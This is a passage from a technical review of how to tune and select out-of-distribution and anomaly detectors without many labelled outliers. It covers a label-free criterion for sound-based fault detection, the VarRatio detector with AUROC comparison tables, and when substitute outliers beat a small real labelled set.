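In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, Mkrtchian (2026) tested a different label-free rule on data from an annual challenge in detecting faulty machines by their sound. For each type of machine, a detector gets 990 normal recordings from one set of conditions and ten from another, and must use a single threshold for both. The challenge provides labelled anomalies for development, but only from other types of machine.

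The criterion favours detectors that give normal recordings similar scores in both conditions. It holds out half of the normal recordings from each condition, builds the detector on the rest, and measures the largest gap between the two conditions' cumulative score distributions. It selects the configuration with the smallest average gap over ten random splits.

On the 2025 data, the criterion's ranking of 45 configurations had a correlation of 0.91 with their final results, compared with 0.06 for the ranking by labelled anomalies from the development machines. The criterion did worse in other years. With 51 configurations, its correlation was 0.81 in 2025, 0.54 in 2023 and −0.10 in 2024, and only the 2025 figure was clearly above zero once the analysis allowed for similar configurations.

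A detector that scores every recording at random also looks ideal under this criterion, because it treats both conditions equally. In three of five tests with different years and audio networks, the criterion selected a configuration that could hardly detect anything. Mkrtchian therefore added a veto, which first removes the tenth of the configurations that do worst on the labelled development anomalies. The table gives the challenge's official score, which combines AUROC measures; higher is better.

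| Configuration chosen by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomalies from other machines | 62.23 | 57.64 | 55.83 |
| Criterion alone | 47.60 | 47.48 | 61.05 |
| Criterion with veto | 63.52 | 56.29 | 61.05 |
| Fixed default | 63.68 | 57.69 | 59.34 |

The veto removed the broken configurations every time, although Mkrtchian introduced it only after seeing one of these failures. Labelled anomalies from other machines could therefore be used to rule out the worst configurations, but they helped little in choosing the best. Even with the veto, the criterion beat the fixed default only in 2025, and that difference was within the noise. Mkrtchian recommends the default when nothing is known about the new machines.

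### VarRatio and other detectors without settings

The maximum softmax probability has no settings to choose, and neither does the untuned reference score from the previous section, which Lee and Kang call VarRatio. VarRatio is the logarithm of the smallest class distance minus the logarithm of the variance, so it does not need the constant α. If a network's features double in size, the squared distances grow by a factor of 4 and their variance by a factor of 16. VarRatio then falls by log 4 for every image, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the version with α, the variance term grows four times as much as the distance term, so α has to shrink to a quarter of its value to keep the same ranking. The best α was 0.076 for one ResNet-50 and 0.007 for another that differed only in its training recipe. This sensitivity may partly explain why α was so unstable when Lee and Kang chose it on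 retrained networks.

The table compares VarRatio's results with those of other detectors, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs. KNN and ReAct had an unfair advantage because Lee and Kang tuned them on the test outliers.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.750 |
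| KNN, best setting | 0.761 | 0.897 | 0.780 | 0.801 |
| ReAct, best setting | 0.757 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.787 |
| Smallest class distance | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.754 | 0.812 |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 0.938 | 0.765 | 0.828 |

VarRatio was best in three of the four columns, but on near outliers for CIFAR-100 it did worse than even the maximum softmax probability. A user still has to choose among detectors that have no settings, and using a published benchmark to choose means relying on somebody else's labelled outliers. VarRatio also needs the training images' features and class labels, which the supplier of a pre-trained network may not provide.

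Lee and Kang also added two settings to VarRatio and tuned them on the ImageNet test outliers. This raised the average AUROC by only 0.5 points, so tuning VarRatio on a small labelled set would help little.

### When a substitute beats a small labelled set

None of these studies compared a substitute with a set of about 20 real outliers, so we can only compare them indirectly. In the earlier calculation with 100 candidates, the candidate chosen using 20 outliers scored 1.4 points below the best one when the candidates were similar, and 3.4 points below it when they were unrelated. Across Mondal and colleagues' five detectors, tuning on withheld classes scored on average only 0.1 points below tuning on a large real validation set for near outliers, and 0.9 points below it for far ones. These figures come from different candidates, but they suggest that withheld classes could often do better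 than 20 real outliers.

Withheld classes are easiest to justify when the expected outliers are new classes similar to the known ones, the detector has several settings, and retraining is practical. Results on them are a poor guide to how well a detector will catch images from broken sensors or scanned documents. For a detector with one setting, adversarial images did about as well without any retraining. Noise is a poor choice unless there is evidence that it works for the particular detector, as there is for ReAct on some networks.

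Diffusion anomalies are promising when whole objects differ, as between species, and engineered anomalies are promising when experts can describe the likely faults. Tuning by agreement between models requires a varied pool of detectors that mostly work and unlabelled data that contains some anomalies. If none of these conditions holds, a published default or a detector with no settings is safer. A small labelled set is more useful when the user expects a specific kind of outlier that no substitute resembles, such as the typical faults of one machine.

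Someone who has a few real outliers can also tune on substitutes, then compare the tuned setting with the default on the real outliers and reject the tuned setting if it does clearly worse. A few outliers are enough for this check because it only has to catch large failures. VRA's results on CIFAR-10 provide an example. By the earlier formulas, a comparison using 20 randomly sampled test outliers and plenty of ID samples would rank the setting tuned on noise (0.745) below the one tuned on withheld classes (0.898) about 97% of the time, even if the sampling errors of the two results were uncorrelated. It would rank the setting tuned on adversarial images (0.890) below the one tuned on withheld classes only about 65% of the time, even if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

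As in tuning, the real outliers should come from several sources. The user should choose the comparison before seeing the results. If the user kept trying substitutes until a setting passed, the check would become ordinary tuning on 20 outliers, and its result would be too optimistic.
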